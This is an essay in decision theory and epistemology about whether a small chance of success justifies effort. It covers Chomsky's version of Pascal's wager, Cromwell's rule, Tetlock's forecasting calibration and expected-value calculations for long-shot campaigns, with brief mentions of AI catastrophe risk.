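# Refusing to call a cause hopeless: small chances of success, rational action and wishful thinking

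## What is the argument for refusing to call a cause hopeless?

People working towards something unlikely are often told not to treat failure as certain. Doctors give this advice to patients with advanced cancer, and campaigners give it to tired colleagues. It also appears in public disputes over climate change and the risk of catastrophe from advanced artificial intelligence. The argument is roughly that someone who considers a cause lost stops working for it, and a cause fails if nobody works for it. Someone who thinks success is possible keeps working and may succeed. If the cause was doomed all along, they have lost fairly little by continuing. This reasoning resembles Pascal's wager, the seventeenth-century argument that a person unsure whether God exists does best to bet that he does.

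### Chomsky's version

On 2 February 1990 the radio journalist David Barsamian asked Noam Chomsky, the American linguist and political activist, how he kept going. Chomsky answered that one takes "a kind of Pascal's wager". Using the environment as his example, he said an objective analyst could argue that only cockroaches will remain in a couple of hundred years, whatever anyone does. The result is predictable if people do nothing, but if they do something, "maybe there's a chance". The more familiar wording dates from 15 October 1991, when Barsamian raised Chomsky's habit of closing lectures with the wager. Speaking this time about human freedom, Chomsky said that if you assume the cause is hopeless, "you guarantee that there will be no hope". Those who assume instead that people have an instinct for freedom, and that opportunities for change exist, may contribute to a better world. Both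 interviews appear in Chomsky and Barsamian's *Chronicles of Dissent*.

Chomsky kept making this argument for decades. The Green House Think Tank's *'Optimism Over Despair' and 'Hope Without Optimism'*, a review of two books, quotes a 2017 version in which pessimists "give up, and help ensure that the worst will happen". Casleton (2019), introducing an interview with him, reports the same choice between abandoning hope and fighting for a better world.

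Laid out as premises and a conclusion, the argument looks like this:

1. If people assume that a cause is hopeless, they do not work for it.
2. If nobody works for it, it fails.
3. If people assume that it has a chance, they work for it, and their work may bring success.
4. Success would be worth far more than the work costs.
5. So people should assume that the cause has a chance.

Chomsky leaves premise 4 unstated, but the conclusion does not follow without it. The argument rests on the consequences of assuming that the cause is hopeless or that it isn't. None of the premises is evidence that the cause has a chance, and in the 1990 interview Chomsky grants that the cockroaches may inherit the earth no matter what anyone does.

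Premise 1 is a generalisation about motivation, and Chomsky's own history is a partial exception to it. He told Barsamian that when he began giving political talks, around 1964, the effort "seemed totally hopeless": a few neighbours in a living room, or a church with two organisers, a drunk and a man who wanted to kill him. Until the middle of 1966 students and others broke up outdoor rallies against the Vietnam War in Boston. He could see no point in it, and he went on. Some twenty years later he expected four people at a meeting in Manhattan, Kansas, and found a couple of hundred. His early gloom was a poor forecast, then, but it did not stop him from working. When Barsamian asked what he drew on in moments of despair, Chomsky said it was mainly a matter of being able to look yourself in the mirror, a reason that does not depend on the odds at all. (One should not lean too hard on the forecast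 half of the story. Activists whose movements came to nothing seldom get to tell it.)

Premise 2 holds if it is about everybody at once. But Chomsky's sentence is about "you", and one person leaving a movement of thousands does not guarantee that it will fail.

### What it means to "assume"

Much of the argument depends on whether "assume" refers to a person's beliefs or to their plans.

A woman leaves work ten minutes before the last train. If she misses it, she will have to pay £40 for a taxi. She thinks she has a 20 per cent chance of catching it if she runs and none if she walks. Her *credence* in a claim is how probable she thinks it is, on a scale from 0 to 1, so her credence that she will catch the train if she runs is 0.2. She dislikes running and would pay £3 to avoid it.

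The *expected value* of an act is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Pascal's Wager about God* illustrates the idea with a lottery ticket, where the outcomes are the grand prize, the consolation prize and nothing. If the woman runs and catches the train, she gains £37, which is the fare she saves minus £3 for the run. If she runs and misses it, she loses the £3. The expected value of running is therefore 0.2 × £37 − 0.8 × £3 = £5. The expected value of walking is zero, so she should run, although she will probably miss the train.

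As she runs, she gets her pass out of her bag, heads for the entrance nearest the platform and does not stop to book a taxi. She is planning on the premise that she will catch the train. Philosophers call this *acceptance*, which means taking a claim as a premise for planning, whatever one's credence in it. Her credence that she will catch the train has not changed, and she would still be foolish to bet on it at even odds.

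### Pascal's wager

Pascal, in *Pascal's Wager*, a passage from the notes published as the *Pensées*, starts from the claim that reason cannot settle whether God exists. An imagined critic replies that the sensible course is then not to bet at all. Pascal does not allow this: "you must wager. It is not optional." A person has to live one way or the other, and a life without faith already counts as a bet. What remains is to compare the stakes. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets them out in a table, with worldly goods measured in "utiles", or units of value:

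| | God exists | God does not exist |
|---|---|---|
| **You believe** | infinite reward | 250 utiles |
| **You do not believe** | infinite punishment | 200 utiles |

Believers do better in both columns, so the choice does not depend on how probable God's existence is. The small advantage in the right-hand column reflects Pascal's remark that faith also benefits people in this life, by making them honest, humble and grateful, and good friends. The infinite punishment is an addition to the passage, in which Pascal speaks only of gaining all or losing nothing.

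The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Pascal's Wager* distinguishes three arguments in the passage, and this is the simplest. The others answer the critic's next worry, that he may be staking too much. Pascal imagines a gamble in which winning and losing are equally likely. A player could reasonably stake one life to win two, since the bet breaks even. With three lives to win, the expected value is one and a half lives, and a player who has to play anyway would be imprudent not to stake one life. In the wager on God, the prize is an eternity of happy life. According to the philosopher Paul Bartha, the argument has remained fascinating because an infinite reward outweighs any worldly gain, even when the probability that God exists is tiny.

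The critic then accepts the logic but says that he still cannot believe. Van Cleave, in *Pragmatic arguments and the ethics of belief*, points out that nobody can come to believe that there is $100 in his pocket merely by wanting it to be there. Pascal advises the critic to work towards belief indirectly, by copying people who once had the same trouble. He should act as if he believed, take the holy water and have masses said. In time, Pascal says, this will make him believe and "deaden" his acuteness. The critic answers that this is exactly what he is afraid of, and Pascal asks him what he has to lose. The critic has a point, since he would need his acuteness to find out that he had bet wrongly.

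### Where the two arguments part

Pascal and Chomsky both weigh a large gain if one possibility is true against a small loss if the other is, and both deny that anyone can avoid betting. In summarizing Pascal to Barsamian, Chomsky says only that if you assume God exists, you either do well or lose nothing, and if you assume he does not, you may be in trouble.

The differences matter more for practical purposes. The prize in Chomsky's case is finite. A better world, or a habitable one, is worth a great deal, but a small enough chance of it would not justify the work. The work also requires real sacrifice. Elsewhere in the same book, Chomsky describes looking back on ten months of "killing myself" with little gained, and mentions a hospital stay that he attributes to handling the strain badly.

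Pascal's wager also differs from political action in what earns the reward. On the usual reading of Pascal, God rewards faith itself, even if the argument only gets people as far as "taking steps to believe", in the words of an older edition of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Pascal's Wager*. A political movement gets its results from meetings, strikes and votes, and belief in victory helps only as far as it gets people to turn up.

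The last difference changes the mathematics, because effort can alter whether a cause succeeds, whereas on the ordinary view nothing a gambler does can alter whether God exists. Suppose that success is worth 100 and the work subtracts 5. In a table like Pascal's, with one column for success and one for failure, the worker ends up with 95 if the cause succeeds and −5 if it fails, while the idler ends up with 100 and 0. The idler does better in both columns, so the reasoning that favoured belief in God would imply that nobody should work for the cause.

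The mistake is to treat the columns as independent of the act. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Pascal's Wager* explains, basic decision theory makes that assumption, while a more general version, evidential decision theory, uses the probability of each state *given* the act. If the cause has a 10 per cent chance of success with the work and none without it, the expected value of working is 0.1 × 95 − 0.9 × 5 = 5, compared with 0 for idling.

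One can also redraw the table so that the act has no influence on the columns:

| | Effort could bring success | Failure comes whatever anyone does |
|---|---|---|
| **Work for the cause** | a chance of success, less the cost of the work | the cost of the work, for nothing |
| **Give up** | failure | failure, with the effort saved |

This is probably the fairest picture of what Chomsky has in mind, and it resembles Pascal's table. But giving up is better in the right-hand column, by the amount of effort it saves, so the table alone can't show whether to act. That also depends on how likely the left-hand column is, how good the chance of success is within it, and how much effort the work takes.

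### Three conclusions

People who use the argument may want to establish any of three things:

- **Leave it open.** Do not give success a probability of zero.
- **Act on the chance.** Work for success even though it is unlikely.
- **Believe beyond the evidence.** Hold a higher credence in success than the evidence supports.

A person can hold some of these claims without the others. Suppose an oncologist tells a patient that about one in twenty people with her disease live another five years if they go through a long and unpleasant treatment, and almost none do without it. Her credence that she will be alive in five years, if she takes the treatment, is 0.05, so she has left success open. She acts on that chance by starting the treatment and arranging her working week around it, because she values those years enough to put up with months of nausea. She also writes a will and tells her children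 what the oncologist told her, because she thinks she will probably die. When a friend insists that she must believe she is going to get better, she can reply that she is already doing everything a believer would do, and that her children are better off with the true figure. (Her reply would need more care if confidence itself improved a patient's odds.) Another patient with the same credence might refuse the treatment and spend the time at home. He has also left success open, but he has decided that the chance is not worth going through the treatment for.

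Chomsky's statements do not all support the same conclusion. The 1990 version is about action, since it offers a choice between doing nothing and doing something. In the 1991 interview he quotes a motto that is also about action, "pessimism of the intellect and optimism of the will", from Antonio Gramsci, the Italian Marxist whom the Fascists imprisoned. Chomsky calls this the only reasonable strategy, and it describes the patient with the will in her drawer quite well.

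Chomsky (1991), in *Force and Opinion*, an essay for *Z Magazine*, goes further. Nobody knows, he writes, whether the instinct for freedom is real. Optimists can point to goals that once seemed utopian and were later achieved, others may draw a different lesson from history, and he finds it hard to see rational grounds for either view. He concludes that people can do no better than to choose "according to our intuition and hopes". But if the evidence favours neither side, it supports a credence near the middle, and believing the hopeful view because one hopes it is true goes beyond the evidence. Chomsky may mean something milder. He calls the belief in this instinct a "regulative principle" that guides conduct, which sounds more like acceptance, that is, treating people as though they want to be free and seeing what can be built on that. He does not say which he means, and a reader who agrees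 with the milder claim can easily end up believing the stronger one.

Cohen and Rogers (1991), in *Knowledge, Morality and Hope*, a sympathetic study of Chomsky's social thought, defend his hopefulness on the ground that nothing known about human nature or social order rules it out. They argue that this consistency with the evidence allows people to be optimists of the will without becoming "irrationalists of the intellect". But consistency with the evidence only leaves success open and doesn't justify expecting it. Twenty heads in a row, for example, are consistent with everything known about a fair coin. Cohen and Rogers also offer stronger support from historical cases, such as the abolition of slavery and the spread of religious toleration, in which they think a basic human interest in autonomy played a significant part. If they are right about those cases, the cases are ordinary evidence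 and raise a reasonable person's credence in success without appeal to a wager.

W. K. Clifford and William James are the best-known opponents in an old dispute over whether anyone may believe beyond the evidence. Van Cleave separates epistemic reasons for a belief, which bear on its truth, from pragmatic reasons, which bear on the believer's interests or goals. Clifford, an English mathematician and philosopher, rejected pragmatic reasons in "The Ethics of Belief" (1877). He describes a shipowner who has doubts about an old emigrant ship, talks himself out of them because an overhaul would be expensive, watches the ship sail with a light heart and collects the insurance when it sinks. Clifford holds him guilty of the deaths even though he was sincere, because the evidence he had gave him no right to his belief. In Clifford's view, he would have been just as wrong if the ship had returned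 safely. Clifford also condemns unsupported beliefs that harm nobody directly, since each one encourages a habit of credulity, and people in a credulous society stop testing what they hear. James, an American philosopher and psychologist, answered in "The Will to Believe" that pragmatic reasons can sometimes justify a belief, depending on the context. He meant choices that the evidence cannot settle and that a person cannot put off, and he gave special weight to beliefs that help to make themselves true, like the confidence of a mountain climber who has to jump. Chomsky's argument depends on James's view only if it is meant to support believing beyond the evidence. Even then, Clifford's example is a problem for anyone who recommends optimism as a way to encourage effort, because the shipowner's optimism was his excuse for not repairing the ship.

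## Should success ever be given a probability of exactly zero?

The case for giving success a probability above zero comes from the rule for updating credences on evidence. It does not depend on James or on any view about whether hope is good for people, and it applies as much to outcomes people dread as to those they want.

### Why a zero never rises

Bayes' theorem relates a person's credence in a claim A before and after learning a piece of evidence B:

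P(A | B) = P(B | A) × P(A) / P(B)

P(A) is the credence in A before learning B, and P(A | B), "the probability of A given B", is the credence after. The top of the fraction is the probability that A and B are both true, which cannot be greater than P(A). So if P(A) is 0, the top is 0, and the whole fraction is 0 as long as P(B) is more than 0, however strongly B favours A.

Suppose a brother and sister disagree about their father, who has a cancer that hardly anyone survives. The sister's credence that he will go into remission is one in a thousand, and the brother's is exactly zero. A scan then shows the tumour shrinking, which is a hundred times more likely if the father is heading for remission than if he isn't. The sister's odds rise from 1:999 to 100:999, a credence of about 9 per cent. A second, independent test of the same strength raises her credence to about 91 per cent. The brother's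 credence is still zero, and would be after twenty more such results. He has to attribute them all to a faulty machine or a passing improvement.

The difference is easier to see in *log odds*, the logarithm of the ratio of the probability of success to the probability of failure. In base 10, the sister's log odds start at about −3, and each test adds 2, raising them to −1 and then to +1. A credence of zero corresponds to log odds of minus infinity. Arbital's *Empirical probabilities are not exactly 0 or 1* points out that no finite amount of evidence can raise that to a finite value.

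The British statistician Dennis Lindley concluded from this that we should give no event a probability of 0 unless logic shows that it is false, or a probability of 1 unless logic shows that it is true. He called this Cromwell's rule. Understanding Uncertainty's *Cromwell's Law* traces the name to a 1650 letter in which Oliver Cromwell, who wanted the Church of Scotland to drop its support for Charles II, asked its leaders to "think it possible you may be mistaken". Lindley would give even the claim that the moon is made of green cheese a probability of perhaps one in a million, because a person who gave it zero would go on disbelieving it even if astronauts brought back the cheese.

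Philosophers call a close relative of this rule *regularity*. It gives credence 0 only to impossible claims and credence 1 only to necessary ones. *Regularity and Hyperreal Credences* (Easwaran 2014), a critical study, sets out the main arguments for it. David Lewis and Brian Skyrms both gave the argument about evidence in 1980. Lewis objected that a person who starts at zero will "stubbornly refuse to believe" some claims whatever evidence turns up. Skyrms also used an argument about betting, which Abner Shimony and John Kemeny had published in 1955. Suppose a woman gives zero credence to a ceasefire this year, although she can't rule one out. By her own reckoning, £0 is a fair price for a bet that pays £1 if the ceasefire happens. If she sells the bet at that price, she may lose £1 and cannot gain anything, so it is hard to see how she could call the price fair.

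The rule that only something impossible can have probability zero depends on what "impossible" means. Lewis meant that a claim is true in no possible world. Easwaran means that the person herself has ruled it out, so someone completely certain that a cause will fail can give success a probability of zero without breaking the rule. She would still break Cromwell's rule, which allows certainty only where logic provides it. Cromwell's rule is therefore more useful for lost causes.

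Neither the argument about evidence nor the one about bets depends on whether A would be good. An oil executive who hopes that a climate campaign will fail has the same reason as the campaigners not to put its chance of success at zero, and the campaigners have the same reason not to put its chance of failure at zero. Chomsky argued that assuming hopelessness has bad effects, but the argument from Bayes' theorem would hold even if the effects were good.

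### Infinite cases

As a general principle about rational credence, regularity faces a problem. Easwaran imagines a dart that is equally likely to land anywhere on a board, and asks how likely the dart's exact centre is to hit the vertical line that divides the board in half. A strip around that line one hundredth as wide as the board has a probability of one in a hundred, and the line is only part of the strip. Strips one thousandth or one millionth as wide also contain the line and have proportionally smaller probabilities, so the probability of hitting the line is smaller than any positive number. But the dart could land there, so it seems that a possible event has probability zero, which regularity rules out.

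Lewis and Skyrms proposed to fill the gap with *infinitesimals*, numbers greater than zero but smaller than every ordinary positive number. Timothy Williamson replied with the example of a fair coin tossed forever. Let x be the probability that every toss comes up heads. This requires heads on the first toss, which has probability one half, and then heads on all the later tosses. But the later tosses are also an endless series, just like the original, so their probability of being all heads should also be x. That gives x = x/2, which is true only if x is zero. It can't be an infinitesimal, because half of an infinitesimal is a smaller infinitesimal. Howson (2017), in *Regularity and infinitely tossed coins*, argues that Williamson made a mistake and that the corrected argument counts against a basic assumption about shifting the series along, not against regularity.

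Regularity faces other difficulties. Alan Hájek, in *Staying Regular*, argues that some sets of outcomes have no probability at all, and that a large enough space of outcomes will force some probabilities to be zero. *More Trouble for Regular Probabilities* shows that under regularity, moving or rotating a set of outcomes can change its probability, which is awkward if the laws of physics are the same everywhere. The dispute continues. Thong (2025), in *Not staying regular?*, proves that four claims about rational credence, each with something in its favour, cannot all be true.

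Easwaran also rejects the argument from stubbornness. The usual formula for conditional probability divides by the probability of the evidence, so it gives no answer when that probability is zero. On other accounts, such as Karl Popper's, evidence with a prior credence of zero can raise the credence in a claim from zero to any level. Easwaran adds that infinitesimal credences are stubborn in the same way. Evidence with an ordinary probability, say one in fifty, can multiply a credence by fifty at most, and fifty times an infinitesimal is still an infinitesimal.

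Almost none of this applies to a patient or a political campaign. The dart example causes trouble because it divides the board into infinitely many equally likely lines. A campaign's success is more like a region of the board, because it could come about in a great many ways, and nothing forces its probability below every positive number. Pruss (2021), in *A Classical Way Forward for the Regularity and Normalization Problems*, notes that endless coin tosses and continuous spinners do not come up in scientific practice, although he thinks that some other zero-probability cases do. Easwaran's way out of stubbornness does not help in practical cases either, because it requires evidence that had a prior credence of zero. The evidence that would change someone's mind about a cause is usually a scan, a vote or a trial result, all of which had some chance of happening. So a person can agree with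 the critics of regularity and still think it a mistake to give a political campaign zero probability of success.

### Doubt about one's own argument

Cromwell's rule keeps a credence above zero without giving any idea of how far above. A more informative argument starts from the fact that people make mistakes. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, were writing about catastrophes, and in particular about whether a particle collider could destroy the earth, but their reasoning applies to any event that an expert calls extremely unlikely. When a report puts the chance of an event at one in a billion, they argue, it has really given the chance *if the report's argument is sound*. With X for the event and A for "the argument is sound", the full probability is

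P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

A report that calls X impossible has shown only that the first term is zero. The second term can still be positive.

Now suppose that a conservation group is trying to save a species of frog from a fungus, and that a biologist's argument puts the frogs' chance of recovery at one in a million. The group is 95 per cent sure that the argument is sound. If it is unsound, they think recovery would have a 10 per cent chance. Then

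P(recovery) = 0.95 × 0.000001 + 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.00000095 + 0.005

or about 0.5 per cent, which is 5,000 times the biologist's figure. Nearly all of it comes from the possibility that she is wrong. Had she said "impossible" instead of "one in a million", the total would still be about 0.5 per cent.

A 5 per cent chance of error may be reasonable, because small chances of error in each part of an argument add up. Ord and colleagues divide an argument into its theory, its model and its calculations. The biologist may be wrong that the fungus kills every frog it infects (theory), she may have overlooked a population in the next valley (model), or she may have made an arithmetic mistake (calculations). If she has a 98 per cent chance of being right about the theory, 98 per cent about the model and 99 per cent about the calculations, her argument has about a 95 per cent chance of being sound.

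Evidence collected by Ord and colleagues suggests that such figures are not too gloomy. One statistical estimate implied that journals would retract between one paper in a thousand and one in a hundred if all journals were scrutinised as closely as the leading ones, and many flawed papers are never retracted. Hospital staff give the wrong dose of a drug roughly 1 to 2 per cent of the time, although lives depend on it. In 1954 the designers of the Castle Bravo nuclear test expected a yield of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15, because their model left out what one form of lithium would do. The Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider, an American particle accelerator, ran for five years on a safety argument with a gap in it before Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom repaired it. The risk was still tiny according to the repaired argument, so a flaw in an argument doesn't make its conclusion false.

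Very small probabilities are doubtful in general for the same reason. According to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), the physicist Michelangelo Mangano spoke of a probability below 10⁻⁴⁰ that black holes from the Large Hadron Collider would cause a disaster. His physics may imply that figure. But for it to be anyone's final credence, the chance that the physics is wrong, multiplied by the chance of disaster if it is, would also have to be below 10⁻⁴⁰, and nobody is reliable enough to justify that.

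### Where the 10 per cent comes from

The 10 per cent matters far more to the group's answer than the biologist's figure does, and it is the number with the least behind it. Ord and colleagues call this term the hardest part of the equation to estimate, and say that people really have very little idea what value to give it. The total changes almost in proportion:

| Chance of recovery if the argument is unsound | Total chance of recovery |
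|---|---|
| 10 per cent | about 1 in 200 |
| 1 per cent | about 1 in 2,000 |
| 0.1 per cent | about 1 in 20,000 |
| 1 in a million | 1 in a million |

The biologist could be wrong in many ways, and most of them would not save the frogs. She may have overstated the death rate slightly, so that the true chance is one in 200,000. She may have missed a second disease. Perhaps only one possible error in fifty is the kind that would help, such as an inherited resistance to the fungus, and recovery would then have an even chance. If the other errors leave the frogs with almost no chance, the figure should be 1 per cent rather than 10. (The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky claims that errors in one's model seldom turn out to help, which would push it lower still.)

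A defensible figure has to come from outside the argument in doubt. The group could set the biologist's work aside and ask what they would have believed without it. If 10 out of 100 comparable rescue programmes succeeded, that would support the 10 per cent, although those programmes may have faced milder diseases. If someone chose 10 per cent because it sounded modest, the resulting 0.5 per cent is also a guess, even though the arithmetic makes it look like a finding. A person who badly wants the frogs to live could easily choose 10 per cent where an indifferent person would have chosen 0.1 per cent.

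A second argument can also lower the total. Suppose an ecologist, working from a habitat survey, independently concludes that recovery is almost impossible, and the group is 95 per cent sure of her argument too. The chance that both arguments are unsound is 0.05 × 0.05, or 0.25 per cent. If recovery then has a 10 per cent chance, the total falls to about 1 in 4,000. This calculation requires the two arguments to be independent. If both rely on the same count of surviving frogs, a mistake in the count would make both unsound, so the second argument lowers the total much less.

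Self-doubt reliably favours the long shot only when the estimated chance of success is extremely low. If an argument puts the chance at one in a million, almost any other figure is higher, so doubting the argument raises the estimate. Had the biologist said 30 per cent, the same doubts would have lowered the estimate to 29 per cent. Ord and colleagues note that doubt also lowers very high estimates, so anyone who thinks victory is certain should make the same correction.

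They also answer the objection that their method would make every trivial act look dangerous, since nobody can prove that dropping a pencil won't destroy the world. They reply that, with no plausible mechanism on either side, not dropping it is just as likely to destroy the world, so the two risks cancel. A similar argument applies to hopeless causes. If someone proposes to cure the frogs by singing to them, biologists might be wrong about singing, but they could just as easily be wrong in a way that makes it harmful, so general doubt about experts gives the group no reason to sing.

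### How often the "impossible" happens

The best-known direct evidence on how far to trust forecasts near zero comes from Philip Tetlock, an American psychologist who spent almost twenty years collecting predictions from specialists in politics and economics. *Expert Political judgment*, Collins's summary of Tetlock's 2005 book of the same name, explains that each expert divided ten points among three possible outcomes, such as a government losing ground, holding its position or gaining at the next election. Tetlock then checked the experts' *calibration*, meaning whether events that they rated at 10 per cent happened about 10 per cent of the time.

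According to a review of *Superforecasting*, Tetlock's later book for general readers, the project covered 82,361 predictions by 284 experts. About 15 per cent of the events that experts gave little or no chance happened, and about 27 per cent of their "sure things" failed to happen. *The Peculiar Blindness of Experts* (2019) reports the same 15 per cent for events that experts called "impossible or nearly impossible".

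The 15 per cent figure supports the claim that, in the kind of forecasting Tetlock studied, "no chance" often meant something like one in seven. It doesn't show that a hopeless cause has a 15 per cent chance. The figure covers "nearly impossible" as well as "impossible", so it isn't the failure rate of literal zeros. The scale was also coarse, so an expert who kept to whole points and thought an outcome had a 3 per cent chance had to choose between 0 and 10 per cent. And Tetlock's questions were about live political and economic matters, where each of the three outcomes was a serious possibility. Few people would have put the recovery of a nearly extinct frog on such a list. The 27 per cent figure matters just as much to anyone who is sure of winning.

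Tetlock's experts were also slow to change their minds. Collins reports that when events surprised them, the more flexible thinkers, whom Tetlock called "foxes", revised their estimates by 59 per cent of the amount Bayes' theorem required. The "hedgehogs", who fitted everything to one big idea, revised theirs by 19 per cent of that amount, and in some exercises moved them in the wrong direction. So people who say "zero" can still revise their estimate, but even a credence above zero can be hard to shift.

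In *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2023) object that reviewers often exaggerated how badly the experts in Tetlock's earlier project had done, and deny that it showed them to be no better than dart-throwing chimpanzees. In 2022 they scored forecasts from 1988 and 1997 that had looked up to 25 years ahead. Specialists beat generalists at predicting which countries would acquire nuclear weapons, but not at predicting changes to national borders. The samples were small and the forecasters had been in a hurry, so this is modest evidence that an expert's "almost certainly not" deserves more weight in some subjects than in others.

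Tetlock and colleagues also describe a mistake that can make a long effort look more hopeless than it is. If an event has a 1 per cent chance each year, and the years are independent, the chance that it happens at least once in a century is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63 per cent. People tend to underestimate how fast such chances add up, and some assume the chance over the whole century is still 1 per cent. Their example is nuclear war, but the same calculation applies to a reform that might pass in any given year. The result depends heavily on the years being independent. If one obstacle blocks the reform every year, thirty failures in a row are a reason to doubt that the annual chance was ever 1 per cent.

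The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* scored predictions that 169 people made in 2022, on 38 questions whose answers were known by mid-2025. Subject experts did about as well as "superforecasters", people with a strong record of prediction. That helps in deciding whom to ask, but 38 questions are too few to test a forecast of one in a thousand. To be 95 per cent confident that a type of event happens less than once in a thousand cases, one needs about 3,000 independent cases in which it never happened. For one in a million, the number is about three million. Lottery companies can quote such odds with confidence because they know how the draw works, but for political movements we have neither that knowledge nor millions of comparable cases to count.

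So a forecast of one in a million about a human undertaking rests almost entirely on an argument, and arguments are wrong more often than one time in a million. This is a good reason to distrust very small figures, but it does not establish the right figure. A group that accepts this might put its frogs' chances at 1 in 200, or might find several independent reasons for despair and put them at one in a trillion. In log odds, one in a trillion is about −12, which is finite, so strong evidence could still raise it. A probability of one in a trillion also satisfies Cromwell's rule as well as a half does. If saving the frogs were worth £10 billion, and the group's work raised the chance of success from zero to one in a trillion, the expected value of the work would be one penny, leaving aside whether anyone may ignore such small chances altogether.

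## When does a small chance of success justify the effort?

Suppose a village is about to lose its railway line, and a residents' committee must decide whether to campaign against the closure. The members are almost sure that the minister has already signed the order, which would make a campaign useless, and they put the chance that the decision is still open at 1 per cent. If it is open, they think a campaign would raise the line's chance of surviving by 5 percentage points. They value the line at £10 million, and the campaign would cost £3,000.

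The answer depends on four quantities:

- *s*, the probability that the problem is soluble (here, that the decision is still open)
- *d*, the chance of success that effort adds if the problem is soluble
- *V*, the value of success
- *c*, the cost of the effort

The line might also survive without the committee, since other villages may object. Let b be the chance of that if the decision is open. The expected values are then

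campaigning: s × (b + d) × V − c

doing nothing: s × b × V

Subtracting the second from the first leaves s × d × V − c. The chance b has dropped out. So have the 99 per cent of cases in which the minister has signed, because the village loses the line in all of them whatever the committee does. Those cases matter only because the committee pays for the campaign in them too. Campaigning therefore beats doing nothing when

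s × d × V > c

The left side is 0.01 × 0.05 × £10,000,000 = £5,000, and the cost is £3,000. The campaign is therefore worth £2,000 more than doing nothing, although it would make the difference in only about one in 2,000 such cases.

The members do not have to agree on s. Dividing c by d × V gives 3/500, or 0.6 per cent, so anyone who puts s above 0.6 per cent should prefer the campaign to doing nothing. A member who puts it at 0.5 per cent should vote against, even though he does not think the cause is hopeless, because by his estimate the campaign would spend £3,000 for an expected gain of £2,500.

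Now suppose that the same money and volunteers could mend the roof of the village hall instead, and that this would be worth £8,000 after costs. The campaign is still better than doing nothing, but the committee should mend the roof. The campaign would be the better choice only if s × d × V − c were more than 8, which requires s to be above 2.2 per cent. If the village has enough money and volunteers for both, the roof is no reason to drop the campaign. Chomsky's argument compares working for a cause only with giving up, but very few people who give up on a cause then do nothing.

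### The added chance

The *added chance* is how much one's effort raises the probability of success, not the probability itself. For the railway campaign, it is s × d, or a twentieth of a percentage point.

A retired solicitor with a year to volunteer might have to choose between a campaign and a prisoner's appeal. The campaign has a 90 per cent chance of getting its bill through parliament, and her help would raise that to 90.5 per cent. The prisoner has no lawyer, and her help would raise his chance of winning from zero to 4 per cent. If she values the two outcomes equally, she does eight times as much expected good by taking the appeal, even though she will probably lose it. But a low chance of success doesn't show that her help is needed. If the prisoner already had six good lawyers and a 4 per cent chance, a seventh would add very little.

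In a series of posts for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute on how to prioritise research, Owen Cotton-Barratt also compares what would happen with and without extra investment in a problem. He considers problems whose difficulty nobody knows, such as building an economical fusion reactor or settling the Goldbach conjecture, a famous unproved claim about prime numbers. He argues that the expected benefits of working on such a problem should often grow roughly with the logarithm of the resources invested, so that each doubling of the budget buys about the same benefit. An extra £1 million doubles a budget of £1 million but raises one of £100 million by only 1 per cent, so it does about seventy times as much good in the first case.

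The logarithmic rule is a starting point for people who know almost nothing about a problem, and they should drop it when they know more. At the start of a pandemic, nobody could have made a vaccine and delivered it to billions of people for £2 million, so raising the budget from £1 million to £2 million would have bought almost nothing directly, though it might have attracted more money. Volunteer groups can face the same kind of threshold. If the railway campaign needs sixty people to deliver its leaflets, the sixtieth volunteer may add the whole 5 points, while the hundred-and-first adds almost nothing.

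### Log odds and the S-shaped curve

How much a piece of work raises the chance of success also depends on what the chance was beforehand. If the chance is 50 per cent, the odds of success to failure are 1:1, and work that doubles the odds makes them 2:1, or 66.7 per cent. If the chance is 0.1 per cent, the odds are 1:999, and doubling them gives 2:999, or about 0.2 per cent.

| Chance before | Chance after the odds double | Added chance, in percentage points |
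|---|---|---|
| 0.1 per cent | 0.2 per cent | 0.1 |
| 10 per cent | 18.2 per cent | 8.2 |
| 50 per cent | 66.7 per cent | 16.7 |
| 90 per cent | 94.7 per cent | 4.7 |
| 99.9 per cent | 99.95 per cent | 0.05 |

Every row shows the same improvement in log odds, about 0.3 in base 10. If x is the log odds, the probability of success is 1/(1 + 10⁻ˣ). The graph of this formula is an S-shaped curve, steep in the middle and nearly flat at both ends. Each doubling of the odds moves a cause the same distance to the right, but its probability of success hardly rises near either end.

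People can get discouraged when their chance of success is very small. In his essay "Death with Dignity", Yudkowsky proposed that people trying to prevent an AI catastrophe measure their work by how much it raises humanity's log odds of survival. The reply *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs* accepts this aim and objects mainly to the name "death with dignity", which its author finds depressing.

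A more serious objection is that the project that most raises the log odds of survival may not be the one that most raises its probability. Suppose researchers give 10 per cent credence to an optimistic theory, on which humanity has a 50 per cent chance of survival, and 90 per cent credence to a pessimistic theory, on which it has a 0.1 per cent chance. Project A would double the odds if the optimistic theory is true, and Project B would quadruple them if the pessimistic theory is true. Each would otherwise do nothing. Project A adds 0.1 × 16.7, or about 1.7 percentage points, to the overall chance of survival, while Project B adds 0.9 × 0.3, or about 0.27 points. But A produces 0.1 doublings of the odds on average, and B produces 1.8. Someone who maximised average log odds would therefore choose B, even though A raises the chance of survival about six times as much.

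Maximising average log odds can also give people a reason to avoid information. Suppose a plan has either a 1 per cent or a 0.1 per cent chance of success, depending on the answer to a scientific question, and the two answers are equally likely. The plan's overall chance is 0.55 per cent, which gives log odds of about −2.26. If the researchers look up the answer, the log odds will be either about −2 or about −3, an average of −2.5. By this measure they should expect looking to make things worse, although it doesn't change the plan's overall chance. A rival plan with a flat 0.5 per cent chance has log odds of about −2.3, so it ranks below the first plan before they look, but above it on the average of what they might find. Since people want to survive, and have no independent use for high average log odds, they should maximise the probability of survival.

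Log odds are still useful as a unit for comparing work. Suppose two people are trying to open a combination lock in the dark, and one thinks it has three dials while the other thinks it has ten. When they discover the first digit, both can agree that a random guess is now ten times as likely to open the lock. But the probability rises by almost one percentage point for the person who thinks there are three dials, and by less than a millionth of a point for the other. Similarly, an optimist and a pessimist about AI might agree that a discovery doubles the odds of survival. To decide whether the work behind it was worth the money, each still has to work out how much the doubling raises the probability, given his own initial estimate of the odds.

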